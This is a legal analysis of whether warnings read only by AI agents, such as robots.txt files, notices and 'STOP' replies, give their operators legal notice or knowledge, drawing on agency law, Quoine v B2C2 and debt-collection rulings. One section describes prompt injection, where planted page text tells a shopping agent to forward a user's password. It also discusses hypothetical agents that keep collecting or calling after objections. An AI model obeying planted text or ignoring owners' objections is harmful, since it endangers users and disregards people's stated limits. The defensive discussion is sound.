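A photographer's company alleged that it sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and that Twitter did nothing. In March 2026, a federal judge in California let the copyright claims proceed, even though the Supreme Court had just held in *Cox v. Sony* that merely knowing about customers' infringement does not make a service liable. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reports that the judge found *Cox* different because Twitter had allegedly ignored notices of specific works, whereas Cox had at least tried to discourage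 infringement.

This preference for detail puts a burden on the people who give warnings. A notice about one photograph proves little about the next, and an agent can copy thousands while somebody drafts a letter. The statutory text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5* lets hosts keep the safe harbor without monitoring their services. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that courts have set too high a standard for knowledge, and would ask what a reasonable person in the business of user-generated content would infer. That proposal seems more persuasive for agents than for video sites, because an operator with good logs could use one detailed notice to search for similar conduct.

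How much detail a warning needs also depends on what the recipient has to do. If the owner objects to all automated access, naming the site and the agent may be enough. An objection to copying certain works has to identify them.

### Robots.txt and terms of service

A robots.txt file is a plain text file at the root of a website that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. According to *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025), Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops voluntary internet standards, published a specification in 2022. The file works only if a visiting program fetches it, finds the lines that apply and follows them. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), 15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored it.

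Site owners can address particular programs by name in robots.txt. Amazon's file names ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question (Modern Retail, *The Amazon Effect*, 2025). That gives OpenAI fairly specific notice. Site owners can't use this method for an agent that has no distinct name. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use against Meta's Muse because there was no user agent to name in robots.txt.

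A website owner also can't be sure when a crawler will read a new prohibition. Amazon tells website owners that its crawlers may use a copy of the robots.txt file up to 30 days old, so a new prohibition may take a month to reach even a program that complies. The file's scope is also narrow. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports Google's position that the file covers crawling but not what anyone does with the content afterward.

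Recent US rulings address whether robots.txt restricts access, a different question from whether it gives notice. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use the file, then reconfigured its own crawler to bypass it after finding that compliance hindered its work. Ziff Davis sued under section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. On December 15, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Three days later, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim. He called the instructions "precatory", meaning they only make a request, and reasoned that they have no effect unless a bot's creator chooses to follow them.

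A sign can inform people even if it can't stop them, so someone who has read "keep off the grass" can't credibly claim to have thought they were welcome to walk on it. If Ziff Davis's allegations are true, they are good evidence that people at OpenAI knew of the objection, since reconfiguring a crawler to bypass robots.txt requires knowing about it. Whether that knowledge matters under other laws is unsettled. In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, Goldman points out that the first ruling depended on the wording of section 1201, but adds that scrapers could cite the ruling to argue that robots.txt is legally irrelevant. His search of the case law produced only 17 results.

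Technical blocks have fared better. Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi and Perplexity over SearchGuard, a Google system that uses CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from software) and other challenges to keep bots out of search results. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on July 31 that Judge Paul Engelmayer had allowed most of the section 1201 claims to proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he held that SearchGuard controls access even though people can see the same pages, and compared it to a facial-recognition lock that opens only for residents. However, a block can be a poor warning, because a refused connection often gives no reason and an operator may mistake it for a fault.

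Chang and He argue that robots.txt can be a unilateral contract offer, which a company accepts by sending a bot to read the file and then taking pages. A contract also requires each side to provide something of value, and Chang and He count the traffic that bots bring to a site as the company's contribution. This works reasonably well for search engines, but an agent that collects prices and sends no customers provides much less. They acknowledge that only litigation can settle the point.

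European regulators may go further. The European Data Protection Board published guidelines on scraping for generative AI in 2026. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects that the guidelines would turn a rudimentary standard into a legal barrier, though Zyte has an interest in the matter because it sells scraping services.

Whether terms of service count as a warning depends on how the website presents them. Courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a visitor accepts by clicking a button. They are reluctant to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which sit behind a link and claim to bind anyone who uses the site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026), the site's owner must show that the visitor had actual notice of browsewrap terms or constructive notice, which the law presumes from circumstances such as a prominent link. Atkinson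 argues in *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) that a bot that copies the terms page gives its deployer actual notice, though this depends on whether the bot's knowledge counts as the deployer's. He adds that programming a bot to skip that page shows that the deployer knew the terms existed.

Even well-presented terms can fail if federal copyright law displaces the state-law claim. A California federal court reached that result in X's scraping case against the data company Bright Data, as Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) describes. In March 2026, another judge in the same district found that copyright law did not displace Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic and returned them to state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*.

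### When a real warning looks like an attack

Developers have good reason to make agents ignore instructions on web pages. In a technique called prompt injection, attackers plant text in pages, emails and product reviews, hoping an agent will treat it as a command from its user. An attacker might, for example, instruct a shopping agent to forward the user's password. Developers therefore try to build agents that take commands only from the system prompt and the user, and treat everything else they read as untrusted information.

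A genuine legal warning on a page looks much like planted text. Both come from a stranger, claim authority and tell the agent to change what it is doing. The words "automated access is prohibited, stop now" could come from a retailer's lawyers, or from a rival seller who typed them into a review to keep price-comparison agents away. An agent with strong defenses against planted text may disregard the genuine warning too.

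But an agent can decline to obey text and still report it. It could save the notice, pause its work on that site and alert a person who can check whether the notice is real. An attacker who faked a warning would then gain a pause, which usually does much less harm than a stolen password. Rivals could still cause trouble by triggering pauses repeatedly, so an operator would need a way to tell whether the site's owner wrote the text.

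Robots.txt partly solves the problem of knowing who wrote a warning. Usually only the people who control a website can put a file at its root, whereas customers write much of the text on a shopping page. But the format has little room for a legal warning. Chang and He note that some websites put terms of service in the file's comment lines, which crawlers skip automatically. An agent built on a language model could read those lines, but it might not open the file.

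A better channel might combine a fixed location, the contents of a DMCA notice and a digital signature that proves who sent it. Copyright law already requires hosts to accommodate similar shared technology if they want to keep the safe harbor. Copyright owners and service providers develop these "standard technical measures" by broad consensus in an open process. Consensus may be hard to reach. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, accused some companies of trying to embed their business models in IETF standards and argued that journalists, researchers and archivists need automated access.

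### Mistaken and abusive warnings

Authentication would prove who sent a warning but not that the sender was right. EFF (2020), the digital-rights group that later filed a brief in *Perplexity*, said that abuse of takedown notices was common and that the DMCA's safeguards had not curbed it. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or a counter-notice (the uploader's formal reply) can be liable for damages. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a dispute over a home video with a Prince song in it, Judge Richard Tallman (2015) held that copyright owners must consider fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, before they send a notice.

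The test of knowledge is subjective, so a sender who was careless but honest can escape liability. Willful blindness, however, can still count as knowledge. In *Executive Lens v. Rapkin* (2026), a lawyer swore in a counter-notice that 17 videos contained elaborate commentary. The plaintiff alleged that the lawyer had not watched them and that at least eight had no commentary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim proceed. A company that lets software send legal notices unchecked could face a similar argument if it believed that many of them were probably false.

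The DMCA also reduces the recipient's risk in complying with a notice. A host that removes material in good faith is not liable to the uploader, even if the material was lawful, if it follows the counter-notice procedure. That procedure requires the host to restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving a counter-notice, unless the complainant sues. An operator that stops its agent because of an ordinary letter has no such procedure and may lose business over a baseless claim. Courts therefore have reason to treat a letter as proof that the sender objected, but not that the objection was correct.

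Whether a good-faith dispute weakens a warning depends on what the rule requires. If the defendant must have known the act was unlawful, an operator with a reasonable argument that the retailer is wrong may not have known that. If liability depends on permission, an operator who disagrees with the owner still has no permission once the owner withdraws it. In the hiQ case, LinkedIn probably had no authorization to withdraw under the CFAA, because the profiles were public, but hiQ still lost on the contract claim. A court order is stricter, because the recipient normally has to obey it while challenging it.

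A good-faith dispute also requires someone at the operator to hold the belief in question. If the operator's lawyer reads the retailer's letter, concludes that the pages are public and lets the agent continue, the operator can show what it thought and why. If nobody opens the letter and the agent keeps running every night, nobody at the operator has formed a view about it. An argument that its lawyers construct months later is weak evidence of what the operator believed at the time.

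## Whose knowledge counts

To decide what a company knew about a warning, a court has to choose whose knowledge to impute to the company. If an AI agent kept working after the warning, the court may have to consider the operator's lawyers and engineers, the user who set the task and the developer's staff. American courts have fairly settled rules for imputing what people know, but no settled rule for a warning that only the software read.

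### What people at the company knew

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* has separate rules for delivering a warning and for knowing about it. Here "agent" has its older legal meaning, which includes a company's employees. Section 5.02 covers notifications, which are messages meant to affect legal rights, such as a letter withdrawing permission to use a website. A notification to an agent is notice to the principal, even if nobody reads it, as long as the agent had actual or apparent authority to receive it. A letter to a company's legal department normally qualifies, because outsiders can reasonably assume the department handles such letters.

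Under Section 5.03, a court imputes to the principal facts that an agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector who hires an agent to buy land for a museum. The agent learns that a third person has an unrecorded lien on the land (a claim to it as security for a debt), says nothing and completes the purchase. The collector takes the land subject to the lien, as if she had known about it.

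The buyer may have kept quiet because the fee depended on closing the sale. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, adds that some principals let their agents know they would rather not hear bad news. An outsider could rarely prove this, and imputation makes the proof unnecessary. But legislatures can choose a different rule. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Imputed knowledge and notice*, part of a real-estate brokerage statute, a principal does not have notice of facts that only the agent knows, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing.

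Under the general rule, an operator knows about a retailer's letter once a company lawyer responsible for such matters has read it, even if the lawyer never tells the engineers. The engineers' knowledge counts too, including what they had reason to know. DeMott describes a seller's agent who notices small piles of sawdust around a building, recognizes them as a sign of termites and doesn't check further. A court would treat the seller as having reason to know of the termites. If the agent had never inspected the building, there would be no knowledge to attribute to the seller, who would be liable only if the seller had a duty to inspect.

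An engineer who sees a long run of refused requests in an AI agent's log and decides not to find out why is in much the same position as the agent who saw the sawdust. The comparison doesn't hold for an engineer who never opens the log, although the operator may still be liable if it owed someone a duty to monitor its AI agent.

It can also matter where an employee learned something. In an English case from 1884, a company's secretary learned at a family gathering of a claim on some of the company's shares. The court held that the company did not have notice, because the secretary was not there on company business. Most American courts, according to DeMott, ask whether the information was material to the employee's duties and whether the employee was free to pass it on. Under that test, the operator may be treated as knowing about the retailer's objection even if its engineer heard about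 it from a friend at dinner.

Section 5.04 makes an exception for disloyal agents. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as applying when the agent's conduct is entirely adverse to the principal. The exception could cover an engineer who hides a warning because the company's software is secretly collecting prices for the engineer's own side business. It could not cover an engineer who hides the warning to keep a company project on schedule, because the project benefits the company. Even when an agent is disloyal, a court imputes the agent's knowledge to the company if that is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith, or if the company ratified the conduct or knowingly kept a benefit from it.

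### When only the software read the warning

Suppose no employee saw the warning, but an AI agent retrieved its text and carried on. The retailer could argue that the agent was doing an employee's job, so the operator should be treated as if an employee had read the notice. DeMott's reason for imputation supports this argument. An operator that would rather not know can set up its agent to discard legal notices, and the retailer would find that purpose as hard to prove as a private understanding between two people.

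Courts can hold people to contract terms that their human agents encountered. *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which homeowners hired roofers who ordered, opened and installed shingles with contract terms printed on the packaging. The appeals court held that the terms bound the homeowners. An AI agent that opens a web page may seem similar to a roofer who opens a package.

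However, section 5.03 applies only to agents in the legal sense, who must be persons under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A comment to section 1.04 expressly excludes computer programs. In a textbook on agency, Kleinberger (2011) takes the same view even of a program that serves as an intermediary. The retailer is therefore asking a court to extend the rule.

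If everything an AI agent read were imputed to its operator, the operator would "know" the contents of every footer on what may be thousands of pages a day. A rule that required actual knowledge would become close to strict liability, and an outsider could create that knowledge by planting text where the agent would find it. A court could limit these effects by imputing only what was material to the agent's task. That would include a notice forbidding the collection the agent was carrying out, but exclude most footers.

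The exception for disloyal agents would also cause trouble. If information held by software counts as its operator's knowledge, the operator will argue that an agent that ignored its instructions and suppressed a warning was acting adversely to the operator. If that argument succeeded, the operator could be less responsible for a badly behaved agent than for a reliable one. But section 5.04 depends on whom the agent intended to serve, and it is hard to see how a court would decide that about a program.

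Some scholars think these difficulties matter less than they seem. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent, since they infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations. That is true, but the usual corporate rules start with knowledge that some human had, which is missing here. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, don't think agency law should apply directly to software, but use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Under this approach, an employee's duty to pass on important information could become a requirement that an agent alert someone when it encounters a legal notice. That requirement would not establish what the operator knew when no alert went out.

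### Software as a mailbox

The retailer could also argue that delivering a warning to the agent gives the operator notice, whether or not software can know anything. A letter can be effective when it arrives in a mailbox, even before anyone reads it. Delivery to an agent could work the same way if that is where the operator's messages arrive.

This idea has good legal support in commercial dealings. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a person receives an electronic record when it enters a system that the person has designated or uses for records of that type, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. But the Act covers only transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and a retailer and an unwanted visitor usually have no agreement.

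The comparison works best for an agent that a company uses to receive messages. If an airline lets customers change bookings through a chatbot, a customer who types a cancellation there has a strong argument that the airline received it. An agent that collects prices is more like a camera on a delivery van that records a no-entry sign. The recording proves that the sign was there and that the company could have seen it, but people don't send legal notices to a van's camera, and the company never invited them to.

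Even if the mailbox argument succeeds, it establishes notice, not knowledge. Notice may be enough if the only issue is whether the retailer withdrew its permission, but it is not enough under a rule that punishes only defendants who actually knew.

Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods among other transactions, notice to an organization takes effect when it reaches the individual conducting the transaction, or when it would have reached that individual if the organization had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and following them reasonably well. Because there may be no individual conducting an AI agent's transaction, a court could ask instead when the warning would have reached someone able to stop the agent. This seems the most sensible rule to borrow because it depends on how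 the operator organized its work, so a court would not have to decide whether the software understood the warning or treat it as a mere mailbox.

### Adding up what different employees knew

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be at fault, but the employees together do. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case for combining their knowledge. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a second employee knew another, the bank knew both.

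The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction. It reasoned that a company should not escape liability because it divides knowledge into small parts, as companies do. But the bank also had to have acted willfully, and for that the court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duty, rather than just adding up innocent facts.

Later courts have been wary of going further. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether the contractor SAIC had knowingly made false claims for payment while concealing conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It rejected a jury instruction on collective knowledge because the jury could have found a guilty state of mind by combining facts known to employees who had each done nothing wrong. The same year, in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America*, Massachusetts's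 highest court considered the death of a nursing-home resident who had left the building without her alarm bracelet and fallen. It held that prosecutors could not prove the company reckless by combining several employees' conduct and knowledge if no single employee had been reckless.

In companies that run AI agents, knowledge is likely to be split between departments. The legal department knows that a retailer has objected, and the engineers know which sites the agent visits. Under *Bank of New England*, a court could find that the company knew both facts. It would be harder to find that the company decided to defy the retailer, because nobody who made decisions about the agent knew of the objection. The retailer would have a stronger case if it could prove that the company deliberately kept legal letters from its engineers, which could be willful blindness. Under a theory called systems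 intentionality, a court would infer the company's state of mind from the systems it chose to run instead of from what its employees thought.

Collective knowledge doesn't solve the problem when only software has read the warning. The jury in *Bank of New England* added together what employees knew. A log entry that no employee has opened would add nothing to that total unless a court had already decided that what the software read counts as knowledge.

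### *Quoine v. B2C2*

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered in detail what a company knows when its software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the orders that kept the market active. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders gradually ran out. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

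The seller was B2C2, a trading company whose software also ran without supervision. The software normally set its prices from other orders on the exchange. If there were too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Thirteen trades went through at or just below that price, and B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

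Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, which made the defense difficult to apply.

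Four of the five judges looked to the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written almost all of the software. They asked whether Boonen, when programming the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a trader who had made a mistake would ever accept it, and whether Boonen meant to profit from such a mistake. The trial judge had found that neither was true. According to those findings, Boonen wanted the software to keep working when there were few orders to copy, and had cut the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. Boonen thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen.

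Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, so the common-law defense would have failed anyway. Quoine defeated only the separate claim that it held the bitcoin in trust.

The most useful part of the judgment for warnings is about timing. The majority held that the relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is formed. It also said that if "the person running the algorithm" learns of a mistake and lets the program continue in order to take advantage of it, a court should take that later knowledge into account. Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6:15 on the morning after the trades, but the contracts already existed by then. If Boonen had realized during the night that the database had broken down and left the software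 running to make more sales, the result might have been different.

Lord Mance dissented. He pointed out that the majority's approach would have required Boonen to foresee this particular failure or believe in advance that every trade at the fallback price must be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Any trader would have recognized a serious error, as Boonen did the next morning. Lord Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades because B2C2 had no good reason to keep the windfall.

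Lord Mance's approach is attractive for website owners because any reasonable operator that had seen its AI agent read "automated access is prohibited" would have understood the objection. But he was deciding whether to undo some of B2C2's trades, not whether to punish the company. It is much harsher to impose extra damages on a company for something it would have known if it had been watching, at least under a statute that requires actual knowledge.

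### Code that somebody wrote and models that learn

The majority's focus on the programmer made sense because B2C2's software was deterministic, by which the judges meant that it always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop its own responses. Boonen had chosen the number 10, so it was reasonable to ask why.

A language model's developer trains it on a large body of data, and no programmer writes code telling it what to do when a particular retailer objects. Desai and Riedl explain that conventional software agents have a bounded set of responses, so an expert can analyze a faulty program to find the error. Agents built on language models have no such limit on the actions they can generate.

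Engineers can often set up a language model to give the same output for the same input, but that does not mean a person selected the output. The trial judge in *Quoine* seems to have anticipated this problem, as he expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

If a court applied the majority's test to an AI agent anyway, it would have to decide who counts as the programmer. The engineers who trained the model probably never thought about the retailer. The person at the operator who wrote the system prompt is a better candidate. A prompt that told the agent to continue past access warnings would be a deliberate choice, much like Boonen's fallback price. If the prompt did not mention warnings, its author's state of mind would reveal very little. The rule about later knowledge is easier to transfer because it depends on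 whether a person learned of a problem and left the software on, which means the same thing for any program.

English lawyers have begun to address similar questions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier ones. The statement covers harms that nobody caused deliberately, according to Lavy, Munden and colleagues' summary, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, so willfulness is mostly outside its scope.

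The Taskforce's discussion of deceit, the tort of knowingly or recklessly making false statements, is the most relevant. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's view that a person is liable for an AI-generated statement only if they either knew enough about its parameters and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. This is similar to the approach in *Quoine*, but it may be easier to apply to a language model, because someone can know what kind of statement a system will make without having chosen the words. A seller that tells its agent to promise every customer next-day delivery, knowing it can't deliver that fast, would probably know enough without reading the messages.

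In a 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, identified AI's autonomy and adaptiveness as possible sources of gaps in liability. It raised the option of legal personality for some AI systems but did not propose reforms. Legal personality would remove the objection that software cannot be an agent because it is not a person. Courts would still have to decide what it means for software to know something, and whether its operator should bear the consequences.

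### Notice to a developer, an operator or a user

If a retailer cannot identify the operator and writes to the developer instead, section 5.02 treats the letter as notice to the operator only if the developer had authority to receive it on the operator's behalf. A software supplier usually has no such authority. Apparent authority is possible, but it must be traceable to something the operator did. A complaints address on the developer's website is probably not enough. An operator that tells websites to send complaints to the developer, however, would have trouble denying that it received them.

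More companies may be involved than the retailer realizes. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts ordinary agency, in which one principal delegates to one agent, with a chain that can include the model's trainer, the company hosting it, the agent's developer and the user. A company in the chain may have information about one customer that it has promised not to share with another. If the company is legally an agent of both, under section 5.03 a court cannot impute that information to the second customer.

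A warning to the operator is even less likely to count as notice to the developer. Courts generally impute an agent's knowledge to its principal, not the reverse, so even a developer that was legally the operator's agent would not be treated as knowing what only the operator knew. DeMott notes that some courts have made exceptions where a statute would otherwise be easy to evade. In *Powers v. Professional Credit Service* (2000), a federal judge imputed a creditor's knowledge that a debtor had a lawyer to the debt collector it had hired.

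The operator cannot use this limit to protect itself. DeMott imagines that the art collector knows a painting is a forgery and lets an innocent dealer sell it as a Vermeer. The collector is liable for fraud because she has used the dealer to mislead the buyer, much as if she had handed over a printed catalog that she knew was wrong. An operator that knows of an objection and lets an uninformed AI agent continue is in a similar position. Because the operator received the letter, it does not matter that the agent never received it.

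A letter to a developer may still affect the developer's own liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable when their systems can do more without human input. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. A detailed letter can make a particular harm foreseeable, so a developer that ignores the letter may lose some of that protection.

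If a user is the operator's employee, the user's knowledge can count as the operator's, as with any other employee. A customer's knowledge usually does not, because customers act for themselves. If a shopper sees a popup forbidding AI agents and clicks past it, the company that supplies the shopping agent may not know about the warning.

### Days 0, 1 and 2

In the example of the price-collecting agent, the operator has notice on day 0, when the retailer's letter reaches its legal mailbox. It has actual knowledge only once someone responsible for such matters reads the letter. If a lawyer reads it on day 3 and tells nobody, the operator knows of the objection from day 3, and the agent's last two days of collecting are much harder to defend than the first three.

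The notice the agent reads on day 1 probably does not add to the operator's knowledge, because the agent is not a person and the operator never designated it to receive legal notices. The log matters if an employee opens it, or if the court asks what reasonable routines would have revealed. An operator that had already received a letter would have difficulty explaining why nobody checked the log.

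On day 2, the engineer's reason for typing "stop" may decide the case. If the engineer had seen the retailer's notice in the log, the operator knows of the objection from that moment, even though the letter is still unopened. If the engineer only wanted to free up a server, the operator has not learned of the objection. A court that combined the engineer's knowledge with that of a lawyer who had read the letter could conclude that the operator knew both that the agent had been collecting and that the retailer objected. But this would not identify any person who knew of the objection and chose to let the agent continue. Under the timing rule in *Quoine*, the attempt to stop the agent helps the operator, unless the engineer knew that the nightly job would start it again.

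## When acting after notice is enough: debt collection and telephone calls

Under the least demanding meaning of "willful", a company acts willfully if it had notice of a restriction and then deliberately did what the restriction forbids, even if no one meant to break the law. Bankruptcy courts apply this meaning to creditors who keep collecting debts. Creditors have sent automated letters for decades and have often blamed the computer, so these courts have repeatedly had to decide whether a software error is an excuse.

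When a person files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay immediately forbids most attempts to collect that person's existing debts. If a creditor willfully violates the stay, an individual harmed by the violation can recover actual damages, including lawyers' fees, and sometimes punitive damages.

### The willful computer

Judge Klein (2003), writing for a panel of three bankruptcy judges, called *In re Campion* "the case of the willful computer." Michael P. Campion of Spokane, Washington, had filed for bankruptcy. A debt collector, Associated Credit Services, received notice of the filing, put it in its file for "Mike P. Campion" and submitted a claim in the bankruptcy for the debt in that file. Later the company took on another debt, owed by "Michael P. Campion". Its program compared only last names and the first three letters of first names. "Mic" did not match "Mik",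 so the program did not connect the new debt with the bankruptcy notice, and the company started proceedings to take the money from Campion's wages.

The panel applied a two-part test, which requires that the creditor know of the stay and intend the acts that violate it. Associated Credit conceded that it had intended to go after the wages, but argued that it had not known of the stay because it had assumed that Michael and Mike were different people. The judges pointed out that the company had already treated them as one person when it filed the notice and submitted its claim. It had since forgotten, but a creditor that forgets about a stay still counts as knowing of it. The judges also saw no practical difference between a program that does its tasks inaccurately and a clerk who does, since the employer bears the risk in both cases.

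Associated Credit objected that this amounted to strict liability. Klein disagreed, because the creditor must still know that the stay exists. Once the creditor knows, it bears the risk of every intentional act that violates the stay, even if it did not intend a violation.

Campion put his damages at $250, the company offered a judgment of $251, and he accepted. He then asked for his lawyers' fees, which he could recover only if the violation was willful. By the time the bankruptcy court decided that question, the fees had reached $6,735. Klein blamed the amount largely on the company's litigation choices. Good faith could not prevent a finding of willfulness, but it could persuade a judge to award lower damages and no punitive damages.

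### Creditors who made a mistake

Some courts have been less strict. *Automatically Violating the Stay?* (Ciccone, 1997) describes a split over collection letters that creditors sent by mistake. In *In re Hamrick* (1994), a federal court in North Carolina held that a government agency's demand for payment was not willful because it resulted from an innocent clerical error. The court thought a harsher rule would impose a form of strict liability on creditors and give debtors' lawyers a windfall in cases where nobody was really injured. A Missouri court had earlier excused a bank that failed to turn off automatic debits from a bankrupt customer's account, a mistake much like forgetting to delete an AI agent's scheduled job.

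The stricter view has prevailed. In the 1990s, federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta rejected the computer excuse in cases against the Internal Revenue Service. A Florida bankruptcy judge even held a bank's computer in contempt in *In re Vivian*. The Chicago case was fairly easy because the debtors had pleaded several times with the government to stop collecting, and it had declined to intervene.

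*In re Martisha Unique Jennings and Markeia Louisa Jennings*, a South Carolina decision from May 2026 published on FindLaw, is a harder case. A landlord's employee training on new property-management software accidentally mailed a notice to vacate to every tenant, including two who had filed for bankruptcy three weeks earlier. She told one of them to disregard it. Five days after the first notice, the software sent them another. Judge Elisabetta Gasparini cited the majority view and found the violation willful, but she awarded nothing to the tenant who had asked for sanctions because the tenant did not prove any damages. Gasparini wrote that a creditor that knows of a bankruptcy must take the steps needed to stop its computers and staff from sending collection notices automatically.

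This stretches the word "intentional" a long way. The employee mailed the first notice by accident, apparently nobody decided to send the second, and the landlord did little deliberately except use the software.

An operator that tries to stop its software may still be liable if the software keeps acting. Kenter's *Computers Are People Too* describes a Wyoming case in which the US Small Business Administration had tried to stop collection against a bankrupt company, Wedco, and pursue the company's guarantors instead, but its computer system still sent Wedco a collection notice. The court rejected the "computer error" defense and left any mitigating factors for a later hearing on damages. If the same test applied to the price-collecting agent, the engineer's "stop" on day 2 might reduce what the operator had to pay, but it would not excuse the later collecting once the operator knew of the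 retailer's objection.

### Texts after "STOP"

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act doesn't require willfulness. If a consumer asks a debt collector in writing to stop communicating, the collector must stop, with narrow exceptions. In *Chamberlain v. NRA Group*, Mehalchick (2026) applied this rule to the National Recovery Agency, a Pennsylvania debt collector whose text messages invited people to reply "STOP". The company received and documented replies from 4,984 telephone numbers, then sent those numbers more texts, which it blamed on a "computer bug". The judge held that a text reading "STOP" is a request in writing, so the further texts broke the law.

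A collector's state of mind matters only if the collector raises the bona fide error defense. It must then prove that the violation was unintentional, that it resulted from a genuine clerical or factual mistake, and that the mistake happened despite procedures designed to avoid it. The National Recovery Agency's defense failed because the company had never talked to its texting vendor about honoring "STOP" requests. The company no longer had lawyers by then and did not oppose the motion, so nobody argued its account of the bug. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a well-defended company would do.

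The appeals court decisions that Mehalchick followed describe adequate procedures as regular, orderly steps, "mechanical" or similar, with a check to catch errors those steps miss. A system prompt that tells an AI agent to honor opt-outs probably doesn't meet that description, because a language model may not follow an instruction every time. A separate program that blocks all messages to numbers on an opt-out list comes much closer. So does regularly comparing that list with the messages the agent sent.

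### Five hundred dollars a call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 sets damages for each unlawful call. It forbids most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has consented. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FCC allowed no exception for technology said to be equivalent to a live agent.

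The recipient can recover $500 for each violation, or actual losses if those are greater. If the caller acted "willfully or knowingly", the judge may award up to three times as much. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin observed in *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026) that recipients have little incentive to sue over a few calls, because the caller does not have to pay their lawyers. The incentive is greater in a class action, because software can make millions of calls.

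Suppose an insurance broker uses an AI voice agent for sales calls. A customer who once agreed to such calls tells the agent to stop. The agent replies politely but never adds the number to the broker's do-not-call list, and calls the customer 12 more times after the deadline for processing the request. The broker owes $6,000, even if nobody there knew about the request. If the violations were willful or knowing, the judge could award up to $18,000. If the agent did the same to 1,000 customers, the range would be $6 million to $18 million.

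Courts disagree about what "willfully or knowingly" requires. According to TCPAWorld's *SEEMPLICITY?* (2024), a post on a defense lawyers' blog, most courts require that the caller knew the facts that make the call a violation, such as the lack of consent. Some courts require only that the caller meant to place the call, while others require that the caller knew or intended that the call would violate the Act. In a junk-fax case, a court chose a standard that includes recklessness, according to TCPAWorld's *KNOWING OR RECKLESS* (2022).

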